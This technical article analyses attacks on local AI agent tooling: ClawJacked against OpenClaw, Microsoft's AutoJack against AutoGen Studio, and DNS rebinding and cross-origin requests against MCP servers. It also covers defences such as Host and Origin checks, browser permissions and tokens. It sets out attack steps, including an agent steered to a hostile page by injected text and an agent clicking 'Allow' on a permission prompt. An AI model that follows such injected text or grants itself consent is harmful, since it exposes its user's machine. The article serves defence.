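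The flaw affected OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.24, and the developers released a fix in 2026.2.25 within a day of Luz's report. According to OSV, the gateway now checks the origin of other browser clients too, limits their password attempts even on the loopback address, and no longer pairs them silently.

### A different flaw from CVE-2026-25253

Some accounts confuse ClawJacked with an OpenClaw flaw from a few weeks earlier. Rootshell (2026), for example, describes Luz's attack but labels it CVE-2026-25253. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the two flaws separately. Its *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* describes the password attack and links to the advisory that credits Luz's team, while its *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) describes token theft and links to a different advisory.

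| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker gets in | Steals the gateway token | Guesses the gateway password |
| Starting point | A crafted link or hostile page | A hostile page |
| Fixed in version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |

In the earlier flaw, OpenClaw's dashboard accepted the gateway's address from a link. If the link pointed to the attacker's server, the dashboard immediately connected to it and sent the stored token, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains. A long random token didn't protect against this, because the attacker didn't have to guess it.

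The confusion probably arose because both attacks can end with a hostile page opening a WebSocket to the local gateway. Even with a stolen token, the attacker's own machine cannot reach a gateway on the loopback address. CyberInsider reports that Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst solved this by connecting through the victim's browser, which worked because OpenClaw did not validate WebSocket origins. The distinction matters for updates because versions from 2026.1.29 to 2026.2.24 fix the stolen-token attack but remain open to password guessing.

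### AutoJack: the agent opens the page

In AutoJack, which Microsoft (2026) described on 18 June, the hostile page runs in a browser that the agent controls, rather than in the user's own browser as in the attacks above. The attacker therefore needs only an agent, not a person, to open the page.

AutoGen is a Microsoft Research framework for building multi-agent systems, and AutoGen Studio is a graphical interface for trying them out. Microsoft presents the interface as a research prototype. A development version included a WebSocket endpoint, on the default port 8081, for connecting MCP servers.

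To test the attack, Microsoft's researchers built a small agent that opens a web address and summarises the page. It used a headless browser, which loads pages and runs their scripts without showing a window. The agent and AutoGen Studio ran on the same machine, and the attack went as follows:

1. The agent receives the address of the hostile page. In the demonstration a user submitted it, but text that the agent had read elsewhere, such as a comment on a news site, could also send it there.
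2. The agent's browser loads the page and runs its script.
3. The script opens a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio on `localhost`. The web address contains an encoded description of an MCP server to start, including the name of a program and its arguments.
4. AutoGen Studio decodes the description and starts the program under the developer's account.

The researchers' page opened the Windows calculator within seconds, and an attacker could have started any other program the developer was allowed to run. AutoGen Studio started the calculator, so the browser's restrictions on the page's code did not prevent it.

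The model only has to open the page. It does not have to follow an instruction on the page or issue a harmful tool call, because the script acts as soon as the browser runs it. If a user supplies the address, the attack involves no prompt injection. Microsoft notes that Prompt Shields, its filter for injected instructions, may stop text that directs an agent to a hostile page but cannot intercept the script once the page has loaded.

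Doussot had already noted that an automated browser could be the victim of a rebinding attack on Ollama. AutoJack applies the idea to agents, which routinely open unfamiliar pages. An agent may open pages that no person chose, when nobody is at the machine. It also often runs on the same machine as the developer's other tools, because the developer is building it there.

### The three weaknesses in AutoGen Studio

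The endpoint had no list of permitted programs, so it accepted any program as an "MCP server". Like MCP Inspector's proxy, it had to start stdio servers and took the command from its caller.

It also lacked authentication, even when the developer had turned on login for the rest of AutoGen Studio. The component that checked logins for the program's web addresses skipped those used for MCP. AutoGen Studio's own developers had intended the WebSocket code to make a separate check, but nobody had written it. A developer who set up a login could therefore mistakenly believe that it covered the whole program.

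Microsoft's account of the third weakness, in the Origin check, is harder to accept. Microsoft says that AutoGen Studio allowed connections only from `http://127.0.0.1` and `http://localhost`. It says this would stop a hostile page in a person's browser but not in the agent's, because the agent's browser runs on the same machine. But a person's browser also runs on that machine, and the Origin header contains the site that the page came from, whoever controls the browser. Microsoft gives the test page's address as `attacker.example`, so a working check would have refused its connection in either browser.

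Microsoft's post does not resolve this. The page in the demonstration may have come from a local address, since the researchers ran it as a local test. Or the list may have been part of the program's CORS settings, which do not govern WebSockets. Microsoft classifies the weakness as "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", which fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is correct, a hostile page in the developer's own browser could have carried out the same attack.

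Microsoft's argument does hold for agents that can run code. A program other than a browser can put any value in the Origin header, so if attackers get an agent to run a script, that script could pass even a correct Origin check.

### Which builds were affected, and how Microsoft fixed them

AutoJack affected developers who built AutoGen Studio from the main branch on GitHub after the MCP feature was added and before the fix, commit b047730. Most users install the program from the Python Package Index (PyPI) instead. Microsoft inspected version 0.4.2.2, which it calls the current release on PyPI, and found no MCP endpoint.

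Microsoft also says no PyPI release ever contained the endpoint, but it reports inspecting only that version. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *autogenstudio*, lists a later PyPI development release, 0.4.3.dev2, from 23 July 2025. The standard installer normally skips development releases unless the user asks for them, so few people are likely to have it. Anyone who does can look for the file `autogenstudio/web/routes/mcp.py`, which defines the endpoint.

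The fix makes AutoGen Studio's client submit the command in a separate request before opening the WebSocket, instead of putting it in the WebSocket's address. The server stores the command under a random identifier, and the WebSocket code refuses identifiers it does not know. The MCP addresses also now go through the normal login check. If the developer has left login turned off, this check does nothing, and the protection depends on a hostile page being unable to submit a command and obtain its identifier.

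Microsoft also advises developers to run the agent's browser under a different operating-system user, or in a container (an isolated environment for running a program) or a virtual machine. A different user account limits which files the browser can open, but it shares the machine's loopback address, so a page using AutoJack could still contact AutoGen Studio. A virtual machine, or a container with its own network, has a separate loopback address, so `localhost` in the agent's browser would no longer lead to the developer's tools.

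## Checking the Host and Origin headers

A local server can refuse most of the browser requests in these attacks before it runs a tool, because they contain a name it should not accept. The name appears in the Host header after DNS rebinding, or in the Origin header of a cross-origin POST or WebSocket handshake. The check takes a few lines of code, but many MCP servers have shipped without it. A server that compares the wrong values can still accept requests from a rebound page.

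### The rule in the specification

Under the Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026, a server that uses Streamable HTTP must validate the Origin header on every incoming connection. If the header is present and invalid, the server must respond with 403 Forbidden. Binding to 127.0.0.1 and authenticating callers remain recommendations.

The rule does not define "invalid", so each developer has to decide which origins to accept. They can check the Origin header against an allowlist, or they can accept any request whose Origin and Host headers match, which is a common way to recognise requests from a website's own pages. Both methods fit the rule's wording, but only the allowlist stops DNS rebinding. The rule also doesn't mention the Host header, although several MCP projects rely mainly on checking it for their defence.

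A server may accept a request that lacks an Origin header. Requiring the header would block ordinary MCP clients, which don't send one. Corgea's *dynoxide*, which reproduces a security advisory, lists Claude Code and Cursor among these clients.

### Which requests each check stops

Suppose again that an MCP server listens on 127.0.0.1:8000. Its developer could add any of these checks:

- **Host allowlist:** the server accepts a request only if the Host header contains `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` or `[::1]`, which is the loopback address in the newer IPv6 format.
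- **Origin allowlist:** the server accepts the same names in the Origin header, and also accepts requests without that header.
- **Origin equal to Host:** the server accepts a request if the two headers contain the same host and port, or if the Origin header is missing.

| Request | Host allowlist | Origin allowlist | Origin equal to Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET from a rebound page | Blocked | Accepted | Accepted |
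| POST from a rebound page | Blocked | Blocked | Accepted |
| Cross-origin POST | Accepted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cross-origin GET for an image | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| WebSocket handshake from another site | Accepted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Request from a non-browser program | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The Host allowlist blocks everything from a rebound page, because `rebind.example` is not on the list.

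Checking that Origin matches Host does not block a POST request sent after DNS rebinding, because both headers contain `rebind.example:8000`. A match shows only that the page sent the request to its own site, and after rebinding the browser treats the local server as that site. `http.CrossOriginProtection` in Go's standard library has this limit because it compares Origin with Host for plain HTTP requests to names such as `rebind.example`. It therefore needs a separate Host allowlist.

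A GET request sent after DNS rebinding also gets past the Origin allowlist. Browsers omit the Origin header when a page sends a GET to its own origin, so the page looks like an ordinary MCP client to the server. The page can't use this gap to call tools, because tool calls use POST, but many local programs return private data in response to a GET. A page could normally fetch data such as AgentAPI's conversation history this way. Coder's fix for AgentAPI closes this gap by checking the Host header as well as the Origin header.

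Checking the Host header does not stop cross-origin requests. A POST from `https://news.example` to the server's real address has a correct Host header, and only the Origin header contains the foreign name. Requests to 0.0.0.0, as in Lumelsky's attack on MCP Inspector, are a small exception because their Host header contains 0.0.0.0, which is not on the list.

An image request from another site passes all three checks because it has a correct Host header and normally no Origin header. The remedy is for the server never to change anything in response to a GET request. A GET that only returns data gives the attacker little, since the attacker's page normally cannot read the response.

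Browsers include the Origin header in WebSocket handshakes, so an Origin allowlist would have stopped a hostile site from connecting to Cline's Kanban server. A WebSocket opened after DNS rebinding gives the same results as a POST sent after rebinding.

All three checks rely on the browser to report the page's site accurately, so they do not stop other programs, such as a script that an attacker gets an agent to run. Stopping those programs requires a credential they cannot obtain.

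A server with both allowlists blocks every request in the table except the image and the non-browser program.

The lists also need rules for unusual values such as `null`, which browsers send as the origin of some pages, including those in a sandboxed frame (a restricted area inside another page). An attacker can easily create such a frame, so a server must not treat `null` as a missing header. The official TypeScript kit rejects `null` and any other value it cannot read as an origin, according to Model Context Protocol's *server/middleware/originValidation*.

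That kit compares host names but ignores ports. This suits developers whose web interface runs on a different port from their MCP server, but a page from any other program on `localhost` also passes the check. The browser still sends a preflight for a tool call from such a page, so the call goes ahead only if the server's CORS settings allow it.

### What the 2026 revision changes for web pages

In earlier versions of Streamable HTTP, a client could send a GET request to open a stream for server messages. A server could also assign each client a session, whose ID the client had to return in a header. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the removal of both.

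The MCP endpoint, the address where clients send messages, now accepts only POST requests. A server that supports only this revision should answer a GET with status 405 (Method Not Allowed). Since browsers send an Origin header with POSTs, an Origin allowlist now covers every browser request that could reach a tool through this endpoint. Many programs also serve other addresses, such as a web interface or a page of logs. These still need a Host check to block GETs sent through DNS rebinding.

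The revision also requires clients to repeat parts of each message in custom headers. For the `read_file` call from the earlier example, they would be:

```http
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_file
```

The headers let equipment between client and server, such as a load balancer, route a message without reading its body. If a required header is missing or does not match the body, the server must reject the request with status 400.

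These headers also make ordinary cross-origin attacks harder. A page that adds them triggers a preflight, as sending a message as JSON already did. If the page leaves them out and sends the message as plain text, the browser still delivers it without a preflight, but the server must now reject it.

The revision of 18 June 2025 introduced the version header, so a server that supports older clients may treat a request without the header as coming from one of them. If the server also accepts plain-text messages, a cross-origin page may be able to call its tools without a preflight, so the server still depends on its Origin check.

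Protocol sessions sometimes protected older servers by accident. A cross-origin page normally cannot read replies, so it could not learn the session identifier it needed for its next request. OSV's *GHSA-89xv-2j6f-qhc8* (2026), an advisory for the Go kit, describes servers without sessions as especially exposed. The new revision removes protocol sessions, so servers must rely on the required headers to keep these pages out.

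The required headers do not stop DNS rebinding. A rebound page has the same origin as the server, so its script can add them all without a preflight. The script can also fill in their values, because the version and method names are public and `tools/list` returns the tool names. Some servers also require particular tool arguments to appear in headers, but the same list describes this requirement. The attack is now slightly simpler, because the page no longer has to open a session before its first tool call.

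### A Host check that left writes open

A Host allowlist alone does not fully protect a server, though developers who have read about DNS rebinding may think it does. The flaw in dynoxide, the database program built with the Rust kit, is an example. The program's MCP server offers tools that add, change and delete records and create tables.

RustSec, an advisory database for software written in Rust, describes two routes to these tools. The first, DNS rebinding, worked because dynoxide used version 1.1.1 of the Rust kit, which accepted any Host header. The default Host allowlist in a newer version would have blocked it.

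The second route would have stayed open. A page could contact the loopback address directly in `no-cors` mode, in which the browser sends only requests that need no preflight. The browser hides the replies from the script, but an attacker doesn't need to see a reply to delete a record. The Host header was correct because the page had used the server's real address, and nothing checked the Origin header.

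A request in this mode cannot be labelled as JSON, so it works only if the server accepts a message labelled as plain text, as the Go kit did before version 1.4.1. According to OSV, a hostile site could send plain-text POSTs that reached the kit's message handling without a preflight and could trigger tools. The kit's developers then required the `application/json` content type and added an Origin check.

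Version 0.9.13 of dynoxide closes both routes. Its developers moved to version 1.6.0 of the Rust kit and set their own lists of allowed hosts and origins. The kit's default Host list would have been enough at release, but Corgea explains that an explicit list protects dynoxide if the kit's default changes later. The Go kit's developers have since changed the default for their Origin check.

### How long the official kits left the checks off

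The Origin rule was in the specification before the 2026 revision, yet the MCP project's own kits did not enforce it by default. The advisories appeared over almost eight months:

| Kit | Affected versions | Advisory | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Before 1.24.0 | CVE-2025-66414 | 2 December 2025 |
| Python | Before 1.23.0 | CVE-2025-66416 | 2 December 2025 |
| Go | Before 1.4.0 | CVE-2026-34742 | 1 April 2026 |
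| Java | Before 1.0.0 | CVE-2026-35568 | 7 April 2026 |
| Rust | Before 1.4.0 | CVE-2026-42559 | May 2026 |
| Ruby | Before 0.23.0 | CVE-2026-63118 | 30 July 2026 |

The affected versions of the TypeScript kit had a protection setting, but developers had to turn it on. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) explains that version 1.24.0 turns it on for servers that developers create with the function `createMcpExpressApp()` and bind to localhost. The function sets up Express, a common web server framework. Developers who configure Express themselves have to add the Host check.

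Version 2 of the TypeScript kit checks both headers under the same conditions and returns a 403 for failing requests before any tool code runs, according to Model Context Protocol's *Serve with Express*. On a Node.js server without a framework, the developer has to call the Host check for each request and stop handling it if the check returns false, according to Model Context Protocol's *middleware/hostHeaderValidation*. If the developer forgets, tests that use an ordinary client won't reveal the mistake, because the server still works normally.

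GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) describes the same weak default in the Python kit for servers built with FastMCP, the kit's simpler interface. FastMCP now turns the protection on for servers that bind to localhost. Developers who use the kit's lower-level transports must still configure it themselves.

The Python kit also had a WebSocket transport, which was never part of the MCP specification. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) reports that it accepted connections without checking the Host or Origin header. Version 1.28.1 added the check but left it off by default, so developers who upgrade still have to turn it on and list the permitted names. Few servers are probably exposed, because FastMCP does not offer this transport and developers had to connect it to their applications by hand. Version 2 of the kit removes the transport.

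OSV's *CVE-2026-35568* (2026) lists all versions of the Java kit before 1.0.0 as vulnerable to rebinding. The advisory text, which Mondoo reproduces, describes the missing Origin check as a violation of the MCP specification. It adds that some web frameworks validate the Origin header themselves and so protect servers built on them. However, a rebound page will still pass if the framework only compares Origin with Host.

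Version 1.0.0 of the Java kit had a related flaw: it always sent an asterisk in the `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header, which lets pages on any site read replies. OSV's *CVE-2026-34237* (2026) lists 1.0.1 as the corrected version in that series, so developers who upgraded only as far as the rebinding fix still had this flaw.

According to PT Security's *PT-2026-38277* (2026), the Rust advisory concerns the missing Host check that dynoxide inherited.

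The Ruby kit checked neither the Host header nor the Origin header. GitLab's *CVE-2026-63118* (2026) appeared two days after the new revision of the specification and almost eight months after the advisories for TypeScript and Python. By then, the same mistake had public advisories in five other languages.

### The Go kit turns a check on and off again

The Go kit had no rebinding protection by default until version 1.4.0 introduced a Host check, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026). Version 1.4.1 added the content-type requirement and an Origin check based on `http.CrossOriginProtection`, both on by default.

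Version 1.6.0 then turned the Origin check off unless the developer configured it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Backwards compatibility and MCPGODEBUG*. A temporary setting could restore the previous default until version 1.8.0 removed it. The page gives no reason for the reversal.

A server built with version 1.8.0 still has considerable protection. The Host check stops rebinding on the loopback address. The kit also rejects messages that aren't labelled as JSON, and developers can no longer turn this check off, so a cross-origin page has to pass a preflight. But by default the server does not validate the Origin header, although the specification requires every server to do so. If the developer adds CORS settings that approve requests from any site, the preflight succeeds and a hostile page can call the tools. A server with an Origin allowlist would still reject the call.

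### Bind address or arrival address

A kit cannot apply a localhost allowlist to every server, because a public server must accept its own public name. The kit therefore needs a way to detect which servers are local.

In the TypeScript and Python kits, whether the protection is on by default depends on the address the developer binds the server to. In the TypeScript kit, binding to `127.0.0.1`, `localhost` or `::1` turns it on. Binding to `0.0.0.0` leaves it off unless the developer supplies a list of hosts, according to an example in Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK (V2)*.

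The Go kit's protection depends on the address where each connection arrives. According to release notes reproduced on GitHub (2026), it rejects a request that arrives on 127.0.0.1 or `::1` with a Host header that isn't a localhost name. GitLab says the protection depends on the bind address, but the release notes are more specific and come from the project itself.

The two methods give different results when a developer binds a server to 0.0.0.0, perhaps to use it from a phone on the same network:

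| Server's bind address | Address to which the page rebinds | TypeScript and Python | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1 | 127.0.0.1 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 0.0.0.0 | 127.0.0.1 | Not checked | Blocked |
| 0.0.0.0 | The machine's address on the local network | Not checked | Not checked |

In the second case, the Go kit protects a server that its developer opened to the network without thinking about browsers. In the third, the connection arrives on an address such as 192.168.1.20, which the Go kit does not treat as local. The attacker has to know or guess that address, but home routers usually assign addresses from a few common ranges.

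Both methods can fail when the server runs in a container. Such a server usually binds to 0.0.0.0, and the container software forwards a port to it from the user's loopback address. A rebound page can reach that port, but the connection normally arrives at the server on the container's own network address. The TypeScript and Python kits skip the check because the server is bound to 0.0.0.0, and the Go kit skips it because the connection did not arrive on a loopback address.

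Go's method can also reject legitimate traffic. Operators often put a public server behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to a server on the same machine. If the proxy keeps the original Host header, a request for `api.example.com` arrives on 127.0.0.1 and the Go kit rejects it. The operator then has to change the proxy's settings or turn off the protection. The TypeScript kit has the same problem if the server binds to 127.0.0.1, but not if it binds to 0.0.0.0.

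The TypeScript kit's `allowedHosts` setting avoids the guesswork by accepting an explicit list of hosts, whatever the bind address. The operator of the public server would list `api.example.com`, and the user of the container would list `localhost`.

### What compatibility costs

Google's fix for MCP Toolbox for Databases protects only users who change the default settings. Before version 0.25.0, users could not make the server check the Host header. That version added an `--allowed-hosts` option beside the existing `--allowed-origins`, but both default to an asterisk, which allows everything, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11624 (GCVE-0-2026-11624)*. The entry credits Jonathan Leitschuh, who also found the flaw in Playwright MCP.

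The entry also explains that the default lets users choose strict controls "without breaking existing setups". Some people reach their server through an office network name or a tunnel, and others use a browser client hosted on a different site. If the defaults were strict, a routine update would make these users' servers return 403 errors, and many would not know which setting to correct.

But users who upgrade and keep the default options are as exposed as before. They may believe they are safe, because the entry lists only versions before 0.25.0 as affected. A security scanner that compares version numbers will report no problem. As Rapid7 notes, the server prints a warning at startup if either option is set to an asterisk. The warning helps only if someone reads the output, but a script or another application often starts the server in the background.

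Even users who set both options could remain exposed through the older SSE transport. Averlon's *CVE-2026-9739* reports that the developers had mistakenly left in an `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: *` header in the code that opens an SSE connection. Averlon classifies this as a rebinding flaw with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. However, the header mainly helps ordinary cross-origin pages, since a rebound page can read replies without it.

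The Go kit's developers found a better compromise for its Host check. They promise not to break existing programs, but they make exceptions for security fixes. They turned the new check on for everyone and provided a temporary setting that restored the old behaviour. They usually keep such settings for two minor releases, but kept this one longer, until version 1.8.0. Developers who need a permanent exception can still set `DisableLocalhostProtection` in their code. This approach requires action only from the few people with an unusual setup, who will notice that something has stopped working, whereas Google's default requires action from everyone else, who will notice nothing until an attack.

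The same kit's Origin check shows why relying on defaults is risky. Developers who followed OSV's advisory to upgrade to version 1.4.1 for the additional protection, and later moved to 1.6.0, lost the Origin check unless they had configured it themselves or restored the old default. After an upgrade, a developer can test whether the server refuses a request with an unfamiliar name in the Host header and another with an unfamiliar site in the Origin header.

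## Browser permissions, DNS filtering and authentication

Header checks protect a server only if its developer has turned them on and listed the right names. The user's browser can block many of the same attacks before a request reaches any server. The DNS resolver, which looks up addresses for the browser, can block only rebinding. A server can also require a secret that web pages do not have, or avoid opening a network port.

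### From the server's consent to the user's

Browser makers first tried a draft web standard called Private Network Access (PNA). Under PNA, the browser sent a preflight request before it let a page from a public address contact a private one, as Fox-IT explains. The actual request went ahead only if the local server's reply allowed it. A typical local tool would not have sent such a reply, so the browser would have protected it even if its developer did not know about DNS rebinding.

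Chrome introduced PNA only in part. Version 94 blocked requests to private networks from public pages loaded without HTTPS, according to Chrome for Developers' *The Private Network Access (PNA) for non-secure contexts deprecation trial is ending*. But the preflights caused compatibility problems, as van Ieperen (2026) notes in *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis at Radboud University. They also gave no protection when a website and a local program worked together, because the program could approve the preflight. In 2025, for example, researchers found that Meta and Yandex apps on Android phones were listening on local ports for tracking data from web pages.

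*Local Network Access*, a draft from the W3C community group WICG, replaces the preflight with a permission prompt. Fox-IT's 2023 article uses "Local Network Access" for the older preflight design, which briefly had the same name.

### Why a check on the address catches rebinding

The draft sorts IP addresses into three groups: loopback for the user's own machine, local for the surrounding network and public for everything else. The browser records which group a page came from. Each time the page causes a new connection, the browser compares that group with the group of the address it actually connected to. A public page needs permission to contact a local or loopback address.

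The page must also be a "secure context", which for a public website means the browser loaded it over HTTPS. Requests from a page to its own origin are exempt only if that origin is trustworthy, which generally means HTTPS.

In the earlier rebinding example, the check would work as follows:

1. The browser loads `http://rebind.example:8000` from 203.0.113.10 and records the page as public.
2. After the DNS switch, the script sends a request to its own site, and the browser connects to 127.0.0.1, a loopback address.
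3. The request stays within one origin, but the page came over plain HTTP, so the exemption does not apply.
4. The browser refuses the request because a public, insecure page is trying to contact the loopback address.

The user gets no prompt, so they can't approve the attack by mistake. If the attacker uses HTTPS instead, the attack normally fails because the local server has no certificate for the attacker's domain.

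This check uses the address, the one thing that rebinding changes, whereas the Host header check looks for an unfamiliar name. *Classify the real resolved connection IP for Local Network Access on Cocoa* (Gower, 2026) gives the same reason for a change to WebKit, Safari's browser engine: the attacker controls the host name through DNS rebinding, so the decision has to depend on the address the browser reached. The faster variant with two A records also fails, because the browser checks every new connection.

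Van Ieperen concludes that the prompts effectively mitigate traditional rebinding, but also lists the standard's protection against rebinding as future work. So his conclusion seems to rest more on the standard's design than on tests of the attack. He did test 0.0.0.0, which had bypassed the older protections, and found that requests to it now trigger the prompt.

### What Chrome, Firefox and Safari enforce

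| Browser | HTTP requests | WebSockets |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | From version 142 | From version 147 |
| Firefox | From version 153 for all desktop users | From version 154 |
| Safari | In development in July 2026 | In development in July 2026 |

The Chrome versions given here come from release plans. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, scheduled the first restrictions for version 142 on desktop and Android. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) proposed extending them to WebSockets in version 147, and three reviewers had approved the proposal by 18 March. A public page in an up-to-date Chrome should therefore need permission to contact a server such as Cline's Kanban board. When Luz described WebSocket attacks in February, it could do so without permission. *Network / Connectivity* on Chrome Platform Status lists a further change for version 154, which applies the permission check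 to background downloads so that sites cannot use them to avoid it.

Chromium also ran a temporary trial that let websites opt out of the HTTPS requirement, and later extended it to version 152. In an older version of Chrome, a rebound page whose owner has enrolled in the trial may therefore trigger a permission prompt instead of being refused.

Firefox began gradually rolling out local network access (LNA) restrictions to all users on 19 May 2026, according to Mozilla's *151.0 Firefox Release* (2026). Until then, only people who had chosen strict tracking protection had them. Firefox 153 turned them on by default, according to Mozilla's *153.0 Firefox Release* (2026), dated 21 July, and CyberInsider reports that the released version of Firefox 154 covers WebSockets. In *Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, the developer smayya left the tests for WebTransport, a newer alternative to WebSockets,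 turned off, so Firefox 154 may not restrict WebTransport.

Developers were still writing the Local Network Access check for Safari's engine in late July. Gower (2026) notes in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* that no permission prompt existed yet. Safari blocks unencrypted WebSockets from HTTPS pages, but this does little to stop rebinding because the attacker's page uses plain HTTP.

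### What the browser check leaves open

Chromium applies the check when a page loads a local address in a frame, but not when it sends the whole tab there. WICG says a page can use this kind of navigation for cross-site request forgery, though the user is more likely to notice. A local tool that acts on a GET request is therefore still at risk. WICG is particularly concerned about pop-up windows, because the page that opens one can control it.

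Chromium also does not yet restrict pages that come from the local network. A hotel's Wi-Fi login page, for example, could contact tools on a guest's laptop without permission.

Proxies are a more serious gap for some developers. Chromium classifies pages fetched through a proxy by the proxy's address. Security testers often run a proxy, such as Burp Suite, on their own machine. Every public website would then count as loopback and could contact local tools without a permission prompt. Rebinding could also work, because the browser connects to the proxy both before and after the DNS switch.

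A smaller gap lets some data through before the check takes effect. Van Ieperen found that a page could put a short message in the opening of an HTTPS connection to a local program. Chromium 144 showed no prompt, and a test version of Firefox sent the message even after the user refused permission. The channel is one-way and can't carry an MCP tool call, so it is mainly useful for tracking.

Users may also approve the prompt without much thought. Van Ieperen crawled 45,000 popular websites and found many local requests, mostly from bot detection, developers' mistakes and attempts to reach an installed program. If reputable sites cause unexpected prompts, people may get used to accepting them. A fake MCP directory, like the one in Straiker's demonstration, would have a plausible reason to ask for permission. WICG lets each browser decide how much a permission covers, so a user who lets a site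 contact one local program may also give it access to an MCP server on another port.

### When an agent drives the browser

Permission prompts need someone to answer them, but browser makers document several ways to grant permission in advance. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* describes a policy that administrators can set to an asterisk to restore the pre-restriction behaviour for every website. Mozilla's *LocalNetworkAccess* describes a policy that turns off Firefox's checks. Android's WebView, a component that apps use to display web pages, grants the permission unconditionally, according to Chromium's *Intent to Experiment*.

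An agent's browser may run with any of these settings. A developer might choose the asterisk because an agent's task kept failing on a site that needs a local program. Every other page the agent opens would then have the same access, and rebinding would presumably work again. Van Ieperen points out that a script can check whether it already has permission and stay inactive if it does not. A hostile page could therefore attack only browsers with permission, without showing anyone a prompt.

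A headless browser's behavior is less clear when no permission has been set in advance. The safe choice is to refuse, and the WebKit code does this until Safari has a prompt to show. Other browsers and automation tools may behave differently, so developers should test their exact setup. A browser that enforces the draft's rules should still stop plain-HTTP rebinding, because it refuses those requests without a prompt.

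Setting the browser to ignore certificate errors, which is common, could undo this protection. An attacker could then serve the rebinding page over HTTPS, and under the draft's rules the page's requests to its own origin would probably qualify for the exemption. The attack would also require the local server to accept HTTPS, which few small tools do.

An agent that operates a browser by looking at the screen and clicking might be able to click "Allow" on a permission prompt itself, and text on the page could encourage it to. The browser would then record the user's consent even though the user had never seen the prompt.

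Microsoft's AutoJack demonstration doesn't show how well the check protects agents, because the test page may have come from a local address and the draft doesn't restrict requests from one loopback address to another.

### DNS filters

Some resolvers discard answers that point a public domain name to a private address. In the rebinding example, the second lookup would return no usable address, so the browser could not connect to the MCP server. One filter in a router or office network can cover every browser on that network, including Safari and old browsers on other devices.

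The filter has to cover loopback addresses, which some setups allow. In Dnsmasq, a resolver common in home routers, the `stop-dns-rebind` option rejects private addresses, and `rebind-localhost-ok` exempts the loopback range. The exemption exists because email blocklists, which mail servers query through DNS, use loopback addresses as coded answers. With the exemption on, the router protects a printer from rebinding but not an agent's tools on the user's machine. A filter must also reject 0.0.0.0, which attackers can use in place of 127.0.0.1.

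Strict filtering breaks some legitimate uses. Companies give internal servers public-looking names that resolve to private addresses. The media server Plex does something similar on home networks to get a valid HTTPS certificate. Developers sometimes test with a public name that resolves to 127.0.0.1. Administrators can make exceptions for trusted domains, but they have to know which ones people need.

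Browsers can also bypass the filter without any attack. With DNS over HTTPS, a browser encrypts its lookups and may send them to a resolver on the internet instead of the one in the router. Connecting a laptop to another network, such as a café's, also changes the resolver, and a VPN can do the same. Protection then depends on whether the new resolver has a filter.

DNS filtering does not stop a page from contacting `http://127.0.0.1:8000` directly, because this address needs no DNS lookup, so it would not have stopped AutoJack or the attack on Cline's Kanban server.

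### A token the page does not have

Authentication works whatever the browser or resolver does. For a local server, the simplest form is a token, a long random string that the server creates and the client sends with every request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: 127.0.0.1:8000
Authorization: Bearer 9f86d081884c7d659a2feaa0c55ad015
Content-Type: application/json
```

A rebound page can still send a correctly formed tool call, but it can't include the token, so the server returns 401 (Unauthorized) and runs nothing. The token check works even if the server accepts every Host and Origin header. It also stops the image request that passed all the header checks, because a page can't add an `Authorization` header when it loads an image.

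The token has to be random. Guessing a random 128-bit token like the one above would take around 10^28 years on average at the speed of the ClawJacked attack, about 300 guesses a second.

There are several ways to get the token to the legitimate client:

- The host application starts the server and passes the token to it in an environment variable.
- The server writes the token to a file that only the user's account can read, and the client opens the file.
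- The server prints the token in the terminal, and the user copies it into the client's settings.

A page cannot use any of these channels, because browsers keep scripts away from the user's files, environment variables and terminal. But the developer can undo this protection by putting the token in the server's web interface, for example in a home page that the server sends to any client that requests it. A rebound page can then request the home page, read the token and use it in a tool call. To prevent this, the server has to check the Host header before it sends the home page, or require the token for that page too.

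A script in a web interface can't add an `Authorization` header when it opens a WebSocket, so developers often put the token in the URL, where it can end up in logs and browser history. They may store it in a cookie instead. A cookie stops rebinding, as it did for Open WebUI, but depending on the cookie's settings, the browser may attach it to an ordinary cross-origin request to `localhost`, which leaves the server open to cross-site request forgery.

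The server must also require the token at every address that gives access to data or tools. AutoGen Studio's login did not protect all of these addresses. The client must send the token only to the right server, which OpenClaw's dashboard did not ensure before it was fixed.

### Removing the port

Operating-system sockets such as Unix domain sockets, like the stdio transport, need no network port. Programs on the same machine connect to a Unix domain socket through a file system path instead of an IP address and port. Web pages cannot open such a path, so rebinding, cross-origin requests and WebSockets cannot reach the socket.

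The choice depends partly on how many programs need the server. With stdio, each client starts its own copy. A Unix domain socket lets several clients share one running server, and the operating system can restrict access to a particular user account. Windows has named pipes for this. MCP has no standard transport for such sockets, so the client and server must both support them. A token works over MCP's standard HTTP transport and can also protect a remote server if the connection uses HTTPS.

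| | Token over HTTP | stdio | Unix domain socket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Blocked without the token | Cannot connect | Cannot connect |
| Program in another user account | Blocked if it cannot read the token | Cannot connect | Blocked by file permissions |
| Program in the user's own account | Can often read the token | Can start its own copy of the server | Can connect |
| Agent following injected text | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

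These results assume that no other service reopens the route, as MCP Inspector and AutoGen Studio did by starting stdio programs on request.

None of the three methods gives much protection against malicious software that already runs in the user's account. A token proves the client's identity but not the server's, so if the tool server is not running, another program can listen on its port and collect the token when the client next connects. A Unix domain socket in a folder that only the user can change prevents other accounts from doing this, but not other programs in the same account.

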